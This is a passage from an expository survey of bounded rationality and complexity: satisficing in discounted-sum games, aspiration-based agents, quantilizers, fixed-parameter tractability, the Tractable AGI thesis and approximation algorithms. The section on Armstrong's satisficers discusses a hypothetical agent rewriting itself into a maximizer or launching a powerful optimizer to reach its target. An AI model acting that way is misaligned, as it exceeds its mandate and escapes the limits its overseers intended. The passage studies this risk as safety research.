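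Bansal and colleagues ran the programs on 291 games with between 3 and more than 50,000 states, with *d* = 2 and random costs. Value iteration for the optimum solved only games with fewer than 200 states. The comparator method solved far larger ones, and its running time grew about linearly with game size. When they varied the threshold in a single game, value iteration for satisficing slowed sharply as the threshold neared the optimum, as the theory predicts, while the comparator's time hardly changed. Part of the difference arose because value iteration had to carry exact fractions that lengthen with every pass. The low costs (at most 5) and short threshold also favored the comparator.

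### Adding goals about time

Thresholds also combine better with temporal goals, which are conditions on the order of events such as "visit the charger again and again". An optimum may not exist under such a condition. *Synthesis from Satisficing and Temporal Goals* (Bansal, Kavraki and colleagues, 2022) gives a game with a bad state and a good state, where the player can always move to either but must keep returning to the bad one. Delaying a visit to the bad state always improves the total, so no strategy is optimal. If the good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives −1 and *d* = 2, staying in the good state for ever would total 2, which no permitted strategy reaches. But visiting the bad state on every sixth move totals about 1.94, which meets a threshold of 1.9.

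With an integer discount factor, the threshold and the temporal goal can each be represented as a finite machine, and the algorithm tracks both at once. The difficulty of the combined game depends mainly on the temporal goal. If the goal is to reach some states and avoid others, the running time remains linear in the size of the combined game.

An integer discount factor is a severe restriction, however, because each move counts at most half as much as the one before, and moves after the tenth count for almost nothing. In one scenario, a robot collects groceries while a person walks about the shop. A robot planning with an integer factor takes the nearest reward and lets the person trap it. The 2022 paper therefore allows factors of the form 1 + 2⁻ᵏ, such as 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. The last corresponds to γ of about 0.89.

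With these factors the gap can take infinitely many fractional values, so no finite machine can track it exactly. Bansal and colleagues therefore round the gap down at each move, which leaves the rounded total below the true one by less than *d* · ε, where the designer chooses ε. Since the robot wants a high total in this version, a strategy that reaches the threshold *t* with the rounded total also reaches it with the true one. If the algorithm finds no such strategy, the result has an additive error, because it shows only that the opponent can hold the robot below *t* + *d* · ε, and a strategy that reaches *t* might still exist. With *d* = 1.5 and ε = 0.5, the values in some of their tests, a failure at *t* = 0 rules out a strategy that guarantees 0.75 but not one that guarantees 0.

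They tested it on 20 versions of the grocery shop and seven of a conveyor belt where a robot picks up blocks next to a person. The largest version had 60,540 states before the threshold was added, and the program solved nearly all the versions within the 750-second limit. The amount of computation rises steeply as *d* approaches 1, because the number of gaps grows with 1/(*d* − 1)². Lowering *d* from 1.5 to 1.125 multiplies the number of gaps by 16. They had no competing method to compare with, because earlier algorithms for this combination gave no guarantee of correctness.

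*Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (2026) extends the comparator from one threshold to several intervals, so the machine outputs which interval the total falls in. This suits a user who wants a total between two limits. Requiring an exact total is harder still. In 2015, Udi Boker, Thomas Henzinger and Jan Otop left open whether any algorithm can decide, for fractional discount factors, if some infinite sequence of costs has a given discounted total.

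### Aiming for a target on average

An agent can easily hit an exact target on average by mixing a result that is too low with one that is too high. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) build agents on this idea in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The agent gets a Markov decision process with no reward to maximize. Instead, it tracks one or more quantities, such as apples bought or money spent, and is given a set of acceptable values for their expected totals. They call this set the aspiration.

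In a one-step example with one quantity, the action "left" leads to a total of 0, the action "right" leads to a total of 10, and the aspiration is 6. The agent goes right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, so the expected total is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, although each run produces either 0 or 10.

In a task with several steps, the agent adjusts its aspiration as it moves from state to state. It first works backwards from the end to find the lowest and highest expected total it can achieve from each state. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a state where totals from 0 to 4 are possible or to one where totals from 8 to 12 are possible. Before the chance event, the agent can aim for any expected total from 4 to 8. An aspiration of 6 is halfway up that range, so the agent then aims for the midpoint of the range in whichever state it reaches, which is 2 in the first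 and 10 in the second. These average to 6, so the expected total still equals the original aspiration.

The proof also works backwards from the end, where nothing more can happen, so the only possible aspiration is 0 and the agent meets it. If the agent meets every feasible aspiration from all later states, the averages in the two examples show that it also meets its aspiration from the current state. Passing aspirations on in this way keeps them feasible, so by induction the agent meets any feasible aspiration at the start. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are correct and that the process never returns to an earlier state. If there are finitely many states, never returning to one also means that every run ends within a known number of steps.

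Dima and colleagues prove the result for any number of quantities at once. For example, to ask for ten pieces of fruit at no more than a euro each on average, the user writes that oranges plus apples must equal 10 and that the total cost in euros must not exceed oranges plus apples. The possible totals form a many-sided shape that would take a lot of computation to find. The agent replaces it with a simpler shape (a triangle, if there are two quantities) whose corners are the results of a few reference policies. Each decision then takes time linear in the number of actions and polynomial in the number of quantities.

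The time bound is incomplete, though, because Dima and colleagues could not prove how long the search for suitable reference policies takes. In their experiments on random environments, the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities, and they conjecture that this holds more widely. With a single quantity, no search is needed because the minimizing and maximizing policies serve as references.

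An expected total can also express a probability. If a quantity is 1 when the parcel arrives and 0 when it doesn't, its expected value is the probability of arrival. A user can then ask for arrival with probability at least 0.95 and damage with probability at most 0.01, and the proof covers both demands if they can be met together. For most other quantities, a guarantee about the average is weak. A heating system could meet a target of 20 degrees on average by keeping the house at 0 degrees on half of all days and 40 on the others. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing actions that keep the variance low, but the guarantee doesn't require it.

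### What a threshold leaves open

The heating system points to a wider objection, that a standard for the result does not restrict how a reasoner reaches it. The best-known version of this argument is in Armstrong's (2011) *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. He considers a satisficer that can rewrite itself and whose goal is met once its expected utility, a number for how much it values the outcome, reaches a target. A maximizer serves that utility at least as well as a satisficer does, because it always takes the action with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Turning into a maximizer may therefore be a simple way to reach the target when the alternative is a complicated plan. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

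A commenter called BruceyB added a case where a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected nine paperclips. A coin toss on a game show decides whether she gets eight paperclips or is offered nine, then ten if she refuses the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too little. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she rewrites herself as one before the toss.

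Sally's problem arises because she checks the target again at every step. If she chose a whole strategy at the start, she could decide then to refuse the nine and wouldn't need to rewrite anything. Armstrong's answer was that she would then be behaving like a maximizer anyway. That is true in this game, where only the best strategy reaches nine. With a target of 8.5, both strategies would be acceptable, and her choice would depend on the rule she uses to pick between acceptable strategies. An agent that passes its aspiration on avoids the problem differently. It would enter the show with an aspiration of nine and, after winning the toss, aim for ten, because the average requires it.

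Other commenters wanted to cap the utility function so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. A one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of ten paperclips, which satisfies an agent that wants an expected nine but is almost worthless to an agent with capped utility. The capped agent is still a maximizer, however. As Armstrong had pointed out in the original post, it will keep trying to raise its probability of having nine paperclips, for instance by counting them over and over.

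Armstrong's inequality proves less than his title claims. It shows that if any strategy meets the target, a maximizing one does too, but not that the satisficer will pick it. The definition of satisficing doesn't specify which acceptable option to choose, and Armstrong titled a 2015 follow-up *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*. The danger also depends on the available options. A program that chooses among 16 packings cannot turn itself into a maximizer, but an agent that writes and runs code might find that launching a powerful optimizer is the shortest acceptable plan. A proof that the agent meets its threshold would not rule this out.

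An aspiration with an upper limit excludes pure maximizing. If the possible totals run from 0 to 10 and the agent must average 6, a policy that always gets 10 fails. But an agent that randomly picks the maximizing policy 60% of the time and the minimizing policy otherwise still passes. Dima and colleagues try to avoid such extremes through how the agent chooses among adequate actions. For example, it can prefer actions close to those of a trusted default policy, or choose at random. The researchers discuss these methods as heuristics and prove nothing about how much harm the methods prevent.

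Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit the probability of each action. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person would take, ranks the actions by expected return and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. No action is then more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If people would take some disastrous action one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 takes it at most one time in 100,000, however high its expected return.

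If the base distribution for the knapsack is an even choice among the nine sets that fit, and *q* is one-third, the quantilizer returns each of the top three sets a third of the time: B and C (47), A and D (32), and A alone (30). It always reaches 30, but reaches 40 only one time in three. Setting *q* to one-ninth leaves only B and C, which makes the quantilizer a maximizer. Raising the threshold therefore means giving up some of the protection. The protection also weakens over a series of choices. An agent that quantilizes ten times in a row with *q* = 0.1 can make a harmful sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

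## Problems that become tractable when a parameter is small

Since lowering the standard does not always save time, a designer can instead require an exact answer and guarantee speed only for inputs with a certain structure. Exhaustive search on a knapsack problem with 100 items would take 2¹⁰⁰ checks, far too many to run, but if the weights are whole numbers and the capacity is 10, a program can find the best packing almost at once. It records the best value reachable at each capacity from 0 to 10 and updates the record as it goes through the items. For example, an item of weight 6 and value 30 improves the entry for capacity 10 if 30 plus the old entry for capacity 4 is more than the old entry for capacity 10. The program needs at most 1,100 such updates for all 100 items.

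This doesn't contradict the NP-hardness of the knapsack problem, because the number of updates grows with the capacity. If the capacity of 10 is in kilograms and some weights have to be measured in grams, the capacity becomes 10,000 and the program needs about a million updates. The method is fast only while the capacity, which is the parameter here, stays small.

### Fixed-parameter tractability

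A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter *k* if some algorithm solves every instance in at most *f*(*k*) · *n*ᶜ steps, where *n* is the size of the input, *c* is a constant that does not depend on *k*, and *f* is any computable function. The function *f* may grow very quickly, but it depends only on *k*. A running time of *n*ᵏ does not qualify, because *k* appears in the exponent of *n*.

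Suppose a database holds 10,000 statements, some pairs of which contradict each other, and we want to know whether deleting at most ten statements can remove every contradiction. This is the vertex cover problem. The statements are the vertices of a graph, the contradictions are its edges, and the task is to find at most *k* vertices that touch every edge. The problem is NP-hard when *k* can be any number. Trying every ordered choice of ten from *n* statements takes about *n*¹⁰ steps, or 10⁴⁰ here. Even if the program tries each set of ten only once, it has about 2.7 × 10³³ sets to check, which would take almost 10¹⁷ years at a billion per second.

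A better method starts from any contradiction, say between P and Q. One of the two must be deleted, so the program tries deleting P and, separately, deleting Q. In each case it then picks a remaining contradiction and branches again. It stops each sequence after at most ten deletions, so it explores at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. If none of them removes every contradiction, the answer is no, because any set of ten that worked would have to contain P or Q, then one side of the next contradiction, and so on, and the program would have followed that path. At about *n* steps per sequence, the search takes around ten million steps.

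| Deletions allowed (*k*) | Steps (2ᵏ · *n*, with *n* = 10,000) | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁷ | 0.01 seconds |
| 20 | 10¹⁰ | 10 seconds |
| 30 | 10¹³ | 3 hours |
| 40 | 10¹⁶ | 4 months |
| 50 | 10¹⁹ | 360 years |

Doubling the size of the database only doubles these times, but allowing ten more deletions multiplies them by about a thousand.

### From minds to machines

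Besold and Robere took their version of this idea from cognitive science. Cognitive scientists often model a mental capacity as a function from inputs to outputs and leave open which algorithm the brain uses. If the function is intractable, the model fails whichever algorithm that is. According to the tractable cognition thesis, people have only the capacities they can exercise in a realistic time with the resources they have. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) explain in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that the thesis matters because experiments use toy situations, and a model of the capacity has to scale up to real ones.

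Marcello Frixione made the thesis precise in 2001 by equating "tractable" with "computable in polynomial time". This version, the P-cognition thesis, states only a necessary condition, since many functions computable in polynomial time have nothing to do with thinking.

Van Rooij (2008) argued that requiring mental capacities to be computable in polynomial time is too strict and risks excluding true theories. NP-hard models are common in research on vision, planning, language and decision-making, and many are based on years of experiments. Such a model may correctly describe what people do and be NP-hard only because it also covers inputs that people cannot handle. For example, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard in general but trivial if the cities lie on a circle. If most cities lie on the outer boundary and a few lie inside it, the shortest trip still visits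 the outer ones in order, so the program only has to decide where to fit in the others. Vladimir Deineko and colleagues proved that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inner cities. Van Rooij therefore proposed the FPT-cognition thesis, which requires mental capacities to be fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice. Every function computable in polynomial time also meets this condition.

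In *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, Besold and Robere (2013) extended the requirement to machines as the Tractable AGI thesis, where AGI stands for "artificial and general intelligence".

1. Computers, like brains, have finite resources.
2. A model of a mental capacity has to work on situations of realistic size.
3. If the model is not fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice, the computation it needs will outgrow those resources as situations get larger.
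4. Models of mental capacities in AI therefore have to be fixed-parameter tractable for such parameters.

The thesis plays a different role for machines than for people. People do understand speech and plan journeys, so an intractable model of how they do it must be wrong somewhere. There is no such evidence for an AI system that hasn't been built, so there the thesis serves as a rule for choosing which designs deserve further work.

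Besold and Robere apply the rule to models of everyday reasoning. Researchers first tried logics in which new facts can overturn a conclusion; for example, learning that a bird is a penguin overturns the conclusion that it flies. The prominent logics of this kind were all NP-hard or worse. Many researchers then switched to Bayesian models, which reason with probabilities, but finding the most probable explanation of a set of observations is also NP-hard, and approximation does not remove the difficulty. Besold and Robere advise looking for parameters that make a given Bayesian model tractable, and using the result to decide whether to continue with the model or abandon it.

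Intuition is a poor guide to which parameter will work. Van de Pol and colleagues modelled reasoning about nested beliefs ("you believe that I believe that you believe") as a problem of updating beliefs about beliefs. They proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP, and that the depth of nesting is not what makes it intractable. A designer who limits only the depth has therefore not secured a time bound, even though people find nested beliefs harder to reason about and several experiments found a marked drop in performance from the fourth level.

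Others have extended the thesis. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) examined the problems that the main moral theories pose for a decision maker, found most of them intractable or undecidable, and concluded that perfect moral machines are impossible, which leaves room for machines that are good enough. Besold extended the thesis to problems that allow good approximation, using analogy-making as the test case, and presented this work alongside van Rooij's at the University of Groningen's Grolog/AI event (2014).

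### Kernelization

A program can often shrink a problem before it starts searching. Suppose it may delete at most ten statements from a database, and one statement contradicts 11 others. Keeping that statement would mean deleting all 11, so the program deletes it instead. That leaves nine deletions, so the program next deletes any statement that contradicts more than nine others. It repeats this step, lowering the limit after each deletion, and sets aside every statement that contradicts nothing.

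When the rule no longer applies, each remaining statement has at most ten contradictions, so ten deletions can remove at most 100. If more than 100 contradictions are left, the answer is no. Otherwise, at most 100 contradictions remain among at most 200 statements, however large the database was. Searching these takes about 1,024 × 100 steps, a hundredth as many as before.

The small remainder is called a kernel. A kernelization is an algorithm that takes an instance with parameter *k* and, in polynomial time, produces an instance of the same problem that has the same yes-or-no answer and a size of at most *f*(*k*), for some computable function *f*. Rodney Downey, Michael Fellows and Ulrike Stege stated the theorem that Besold and Robere rely on, that a problem is fixed-parameter tractable exactly when it has a kernelization. (The problem must also be decidable.)

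A problem with a kernelization is fixed-parameter tractable, because a program can shrink the instance in polynomial time and then solve the kernel by any method that halts, in a time that depends only on *k*. Conversely, if an algorithm solves the problem in at most *f*(*k*) · *n*ᶜ steps, a program can build a kernel by running that algorithm for *n*ᶜ⁺¹ steps. If the algorithm finishes, the program replaces the input with a tiny instance that has the same answer. If it doesn't finish, then *f*(*k*) · *n*ᶜ exceeds *n*ᶜ⁺¹, so *n* is less than *f*(*k*) and the input is already small enough to serve as the kernel.

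A kernel from this proof may be too large to help. If the algorithm's running time is 2ᵏ · *n*, the kernel's size can approach 2ᵏ, which is about a billion for *k* = 30. For the same *k*, the rule about contradictions leaves at most 900 contradictions.

Besold and Robere suggest that kernelization could be a formal model of how people simplify problems. Researchers who run experiments on problem solving report that people often reduce a complex problem to a simpler one with the same solution. Psychologists who study heuristics likewise argue that people avoid full logical or probabilistic reasoning by simplifying first, but according to Besold and Robere, they had no accepted formal account of this simplification. The theorem offers a start by identifying the problems that allow such a reduction. Besold and Robere also speculate that the mind has a specialized structure for computing the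 reduced problem, and that AI systems might eventually imitate it.

This remains a hypothesis, because the theorem shows that a reduction exists but not that people carry it out. The match with heuristics is also loose, since a kernel preserves the answer exactly and many heuristics do not. Someone who packs a knapsack in order of value per unit of weight has simplified the problem, but can end up with a total value of 32 when 47 was possible. Simon's satisficer who solves a simplified model of the world isn't guaranteed an exact answer either.

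Cognitive scientists have also proposed that people avoid intractability by using an "adaptive toolbox" of quick heuristics that evolution supplied, each suited to some situations. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue that this and two similar proposals only move the intractable problem from the mind to evolution. An engineer choosing heuristics for a machine may face the same problem.

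### Objections to the thesis

Besold and Robere argue that complexity theory applies to real computers, even though the theory covers inputs of unlimited size and every real computer is finite. They say that the theory describes how fast the need for resources grows, and that we should read a hardness result as a limit on the size of problem a finite system can solve comfortably. Faster hardware raises this limit only a little. Exhaustive search can pack 50 items in about thirteen days, and a computer a thousand times faster could pack 60 in the same time. But NP-hardness alone doesn't determine the exact limit, and a cleverer algorithm than exhaustive search may pack many more items in that time.

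Other critics find the class too permissive. The definition allows any computable *f*, and if *f*(*k*) is 2 to the power 2ᵏ, the bound for *k* = 10 has more than 300 digits. Besold and Robere concede that calling such problems efficiently solvable takes judgement, but they note that most known algorithms for them have a reasonable *f*, and they regard one that grows like 2ᵏ as effective where *k* is sure to be small. A few AI researchers wanted a much stricter limit, with human-level thinking taking linear time or less. Besold and Robere replied that they are not attached to their exact boundary and chose it because it matches concepts already in use. For guaranteeing that a reasoner meets a deadline, the actual formula matters more than the name of the class, because only the formula can be compared with the deadline.

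The claim that a parameter is "small in practice" is empirical, and no proof about the algorithm can support it. Someone has to measure the parameter in the situations where the system will work, and those situations can change. A designer can protect the time bound by having the program check the parameter first. The database program has *k* from the start, and a route planner can quickly count the cities inside the boundary. If the formula gives a time beyond the deadline, the program declines the task. Every answer it gives is then exact and on time, but the designer can find out how often it will decline only by measuring the parameter.

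### Are hard cases rare?

A broader objection to premise 3 is that most instances of an NP-hard problem may be easy in practice, whether or not anyone has found a parameter that explains why. The essayist Gwern argues this in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, against the claim that computational complexity will keep AI weak. The writer Ramez Naam, for example, supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself (√2 is about 70% of 2), and runaway improvement would stop.

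Gwern spells out the premises that such an argument needs. Most tasks that matter must be NP-hard or harder, so that even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Solving slightly larger problems must bring only slightly greater rewards, and these extra rewards must add up to little over time. He accepts that the conclusion follows from these premises but considers each one questionable or false.

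Hardness proofs usually apply to exact, general methods in the worst case, and a program can often give up exactness, generality or good worst-case performance. Solvers have found the shortest tours through as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 a tour of 1,904,711 cities was within 0.0474% of the optimum. Programs that test whether logical formulas can be true handle millions of variables, although that problem is also NP-hard. An engineer can also change the task, for instance by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot doesn't need to see as well as a person.

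Complexity classes also ignore constant factors. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one runs thousands of times faster or has far more computers. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP-hard problems efficiently, because they would only need better imperfect heuristics than ours. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, similarly argues that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI.

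Recent progress supports the view that hard cases are seldom an obstacle in practice. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that AI and other advances in computing already deliver most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbreakable. The codes are an important exception because cryptographers construct hard instances on purpose. An instance that is rare among everyday problems can therefore still appear whenever someone chooses to construct it.

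The same applies to Gwern's example of Quicksort, a sorting method that is usually faster than its rivals but takes time proportional to *n*² on its worst inputs. An attacker can make a server unresponsive by sending it those inputs. Good average performance is therefore strong evidence that an AI will be capable, but weak evidence that it will always meet its deadline. Gwern's argument refutes the claim that complexity makes AI feeble, but if P ≠ NP, it is still impossible to guarantee fast, exact answers to every instance of an NP-hard problem. Fixed-parameter tractability is one way to turn the observation that "real cases are easy" into a guarantee, because it identifies the structure that makes them easy.

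### Can a machine learn to behave like a person?

Van Rooij, who proposed the FPT-cognition thesis in 2008, later applied complexity theory to the making of AI systems in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), where she, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that obtaining human-like AI by learning from data is intractable.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution 𝒟 of situations and the behaviour that people show in them. The data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, present or future, and a suitable program is certain to exist. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than a given size, such that

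Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*),

where *s* is a random situation described in *n* bits, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ is the set of those that people might show in *s*. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour blindly. The margin ε(*n*) only has to be at least 1/*n*ᵈ for some constant *d*. With two behaviours, one of them human-like, situations of 100 bits and *d* = 2, the program needs to be right 50.01% of the time. Even then, Dr. Ingenia does not have to succeed on every attempt, as long as her probability of success is not negligible.

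The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of random pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is a single bit, with a promise that either a small, fast program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that telling these cases apart is intractable under standard assumptions. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could run it on the pairs several times and test the resulting programs on fresh pairs. If one of them beats chance by a clear margin, a perfect predictor must exist, and otherwise it almost certainly doesn't. A fast learner would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so under the same assumptions no fast learner exists.

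Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that claims that human-level AI will inevitably arrive are false, and that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that departs from human behaviour in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks in loose tests. The theorem concerns the difficulty of finding the program, and it holds even if every candidate program runs in polynomial time. A learned reasoner could therefore meet every deadline and still give answers that aren't good enough.

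Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the meaning of 𝒟 changes during the argument. At the start it is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time, because the learner must handle any pairs given in Perfect-vs-Chance. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on those pairs. The proof establishes that no fast method learns every such distribution, which computer scientists already believed.

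Guerzhoy shows the error by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet". The proof applies unchanged, yet a neural network learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The proof would even apply to telling dark images from bright ones. The mistake resembles concluding that a knapsack of capacity 10 is hard to pack because the knapsack problem is NP-hard.

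Dr. Ingenia's task is harder than the real one in one respect, because Van Rooij and colleagues require a method that works for every distribution. Its difficulty is therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. The idealized conditions do not repair their argument that if her task is hard with perfect data, the real one must be harder still.

Guerzhoy considers ways to mend the proof. One is to define human behaviour mathematically and show that this distribution is hard to learn, but nobody has such a definition. Another is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody could learn to predict from examples, such as encryption with a secret key. However, people have little working memory and usually write down intermediate steps, which would make learning easier if the data included them. A proof would also have to deal with inductive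 bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. For example, networks designed for images learn photographs easily because their built-in assumptions suit photographs. Guerzhoy does not claim that anyone will find assumptions that suit human behaviour as a whole, or that human-level AI is feasible.

His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorted arguments against language models by whether they call human-level language uncomputable, intractable, unlearnable from feasible amounts of data, beyond what the models can represent, or not a matter of computation at all. He found that a surprising number, including the Ingenia argument, are claims about learnability. The classification doesn't cover every case against AI. For instance,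 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that human-level AI is impossible because no model can capture the behaviour of complex systems such as people. A flaw in the Ingenia proof does not affect that argument.

Guerzhoy adds that sceptics who assume P ≠ NP may be assuming their conclusion. Evolution is a physical process, and it produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, he argues, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. But his own reply to van Rooij and colleagues suggests a third possibility. Evolution had to succeed only once, in one environment, so it may have solved an easy instance of a problem that is intractable in general.

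## Approximation and its limits

When no parameter of a problem is sure to be small, a designer can give up exactness and guarantee an answer within a fixed factor of the best value on every input. An approximation algorithm does this in polynomial time, and the factor is called its approximation ratio. For a minimization problem, a ratio of 2 means that the answer's value is never more than twice the minimum. The class APX contains the optimization problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm with a constant ratio, one that does not get worse as the inputs grow.

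### From half the best value to any share of it

Packing a knapsack in order of value per unit of weight does not guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value. For example, a knapsack might have a capacity of 1,000 and two candidate items, one with weight 1 and value 2, the other with weight 1,000 and value 1,000. The rule packs the small item first, which leaves no room for the large one, and ends with 0.2% of the best value.

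A small change repairs this. The program discards items too heavy to fit on their own, packs the rest by the rule, and returns either that packing or the single most valuable item, whichever is worth more. Its answer is always worth at least half the optimum. The first item that doesn't fit and the items packed before it are together worth at least as much as the best load with cutting allowed, and so at least as much as the best real packing. Either that item or the items packed before it must therefore be worth at least half the best real packing. In the four-item knapsack, the program packs A (worth 30) but can't fit B (worth 24), and their total of 54 exceeds the optimum of 47.

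An approximation scheme lets the user choose an error ε and returns an answer worth at least (1 − ε) · OPT. A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) takes polynomial time for each fixed ε, but that time may grow like *n* to the power 1/ε, as Yadav, Hsu and colleagues (2022) note in *How Well Can Humans Approximate Optimality in Computationally Hard Problems?* For 100 items, that is 10⁴ steps at ε = 0.5 and 10²⁰ at ε = 0.1. A fully polynomial scheme (FPTAS) avoids this growth because its running time is polynomial in both *n* and 1/ε.

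The knapsack problem has a fully polynomial scheme that rounds the values. If the largest value is *v*ₘₐₓ, the program divides every value by *K* = ε · *v*ₘₐₓ/*n* and rounds down. With ε = 0.2 and the four items, *K* is 0.2 × 30/4 = 1.5.

| Item | Weight | Value | Value divided by 1.5 | Rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 24 | 16 | 16 |
| C | 5 | 23 | 15.33 | 15 |
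| D | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |

The program then solves the rounded problem exactly. It keeps a record like the one for small capacities, except that each entry holds the lightest set that reaches a given total rounded value, from 0 to 52. Of the sets that fit, B and C together have the highest rounded total, 31, so the program returns them. Their true value is 47, which happens to be the optimum.

The guarantee is weaker than that. Rounding costs each item less than 1.5 in value, so it costs any packing of four items less than 6. The packing that looks best after rounding is therefore worth more than OPT − 6. Because A fits on its own, OPT is at least 30, and 6 is at most 20% of it. For any knapsack, the value of the returned packing *S* satisfies

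*v*(*S*) ≥ OPT − *n* · *K* = OPT − ε · *v*ₘₐₓ ≥ (1 − ε) · OPT.

No rounded value exceeds *n*/ε, so the record has at most about *n*²/ε entries, and processing *n* items takes on the order of *n*³/ε updates. For four items and ε = 0.2, that is 320 updates, which is worse than checking all 16 sets. For 100 items, it is five million updates at ε = 0.2 or a hundred million at ε = 0.01, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ sets. Multiplying every value by 11, the trick that rules out a fixed additive error, has no effect here because *K* grows by the same factor.

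An approximation ratio still leaves some threshold questions open. Suppose the user needs a packing worth at least 40 and runs the scheme with ε = 0.2. If it returns less than 32, no packing reaches 40. If it returns 35, a packing that reaches 40 may or may not exist, and the user has to try a smaller ε. With whole-number values, an ε below 1/OPT guarantees an exact answer, but the running time grows with the values, so adding one digit to each value multiplies the running time by ten.

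### Checking a ratio by machine

The database problem is to delete as few statements as possible so that no two of those left contradict each other. The program achieves a ratio of 2 by picking any two statements that contradict each other, deleting both, and repeating until no contradictions remain. The pairs it picks never share a statement, and every solution must delete at least one statement from each pair, so the program deletes at most twice as many as necessary. According to a University of Washington lecture, whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve even a ratio of 1.9999999 is an open problem.

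In 2020 Robin Eßmann, Tobias Nipkow and colleagues checked the proof for this algorithm in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. They did the same for approximation algorithms that pack bins and spread jobs over machines. Such proofs rest on a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the loop starts and after each pass. Here the invariant is that the program has deleted exactly two statements for each contradiction it picked, and that no two of those contradictions share a statement. When the loop ends, no contradiction remains, and the ratio follows from the invariant. They also found gaps in published proofs and improved one of the known ratios.

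The checked proof establishes the approximation ratio for every database without requiring anyone to know the optimum. It does not cover the running time.

### Ratios that no fast algorithm reaches

Deleting the fewest statements is the same task as keeping the most, but an approximation ratio for deletions does not carry over to the number of statements kept. If the best solution deletes 5,000 statements out of 10,000, a program with a ratio of 2 may delete all 10,000. Finding the largest set of compatible statements is the maximum clique problem. According to the University of Washington lecture, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for this problem has a ratio better than about *n*¹⁻ᵟ, for any δ above zero, which is little better than the ratio of *n* achieved by keeping a single statement.

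For other problems, polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee a certain constant ratio but no better. In MAX-3SAT, the input is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each with three different variables, and the aim is to make as many clauses true as possible. A clause is false under only one of the eight settings of its variables, so setting every variable by coin toss makes 7/8 of the clauses true on average. A program can guarantee at least that share without randomness by fixing the variables one at a time, always choosing the value that gives the higher average number of true clauses if the remaining variables are set by coin toss. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a larger constant share, such as 88%, even when some setting makes every clause true. MAX-3SAT is therefore in APX but has no approximation scheme.

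For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, no fast program can guarantee a tour within a constant ratio of the shortest unless P = NP. If a fast program always found a tour at most 100 times as long as the shortest, it could solve an NP-complete problem: deciding whether a road map has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Given ten towns, we set the distance between two towns to 1 if a road joins them and to 1,001 if not. If a round trip by road exists, the shortest tour has length 10, so the program must return a tour of length at most 1,000, which can use only roads. If no such trip exists, every tour has length at least 1,010. The length of the program's tour therefore shows whether a round trip by road exists. The same proof works for more towns or another ratio if 1,001 is replaced with a large enough number.

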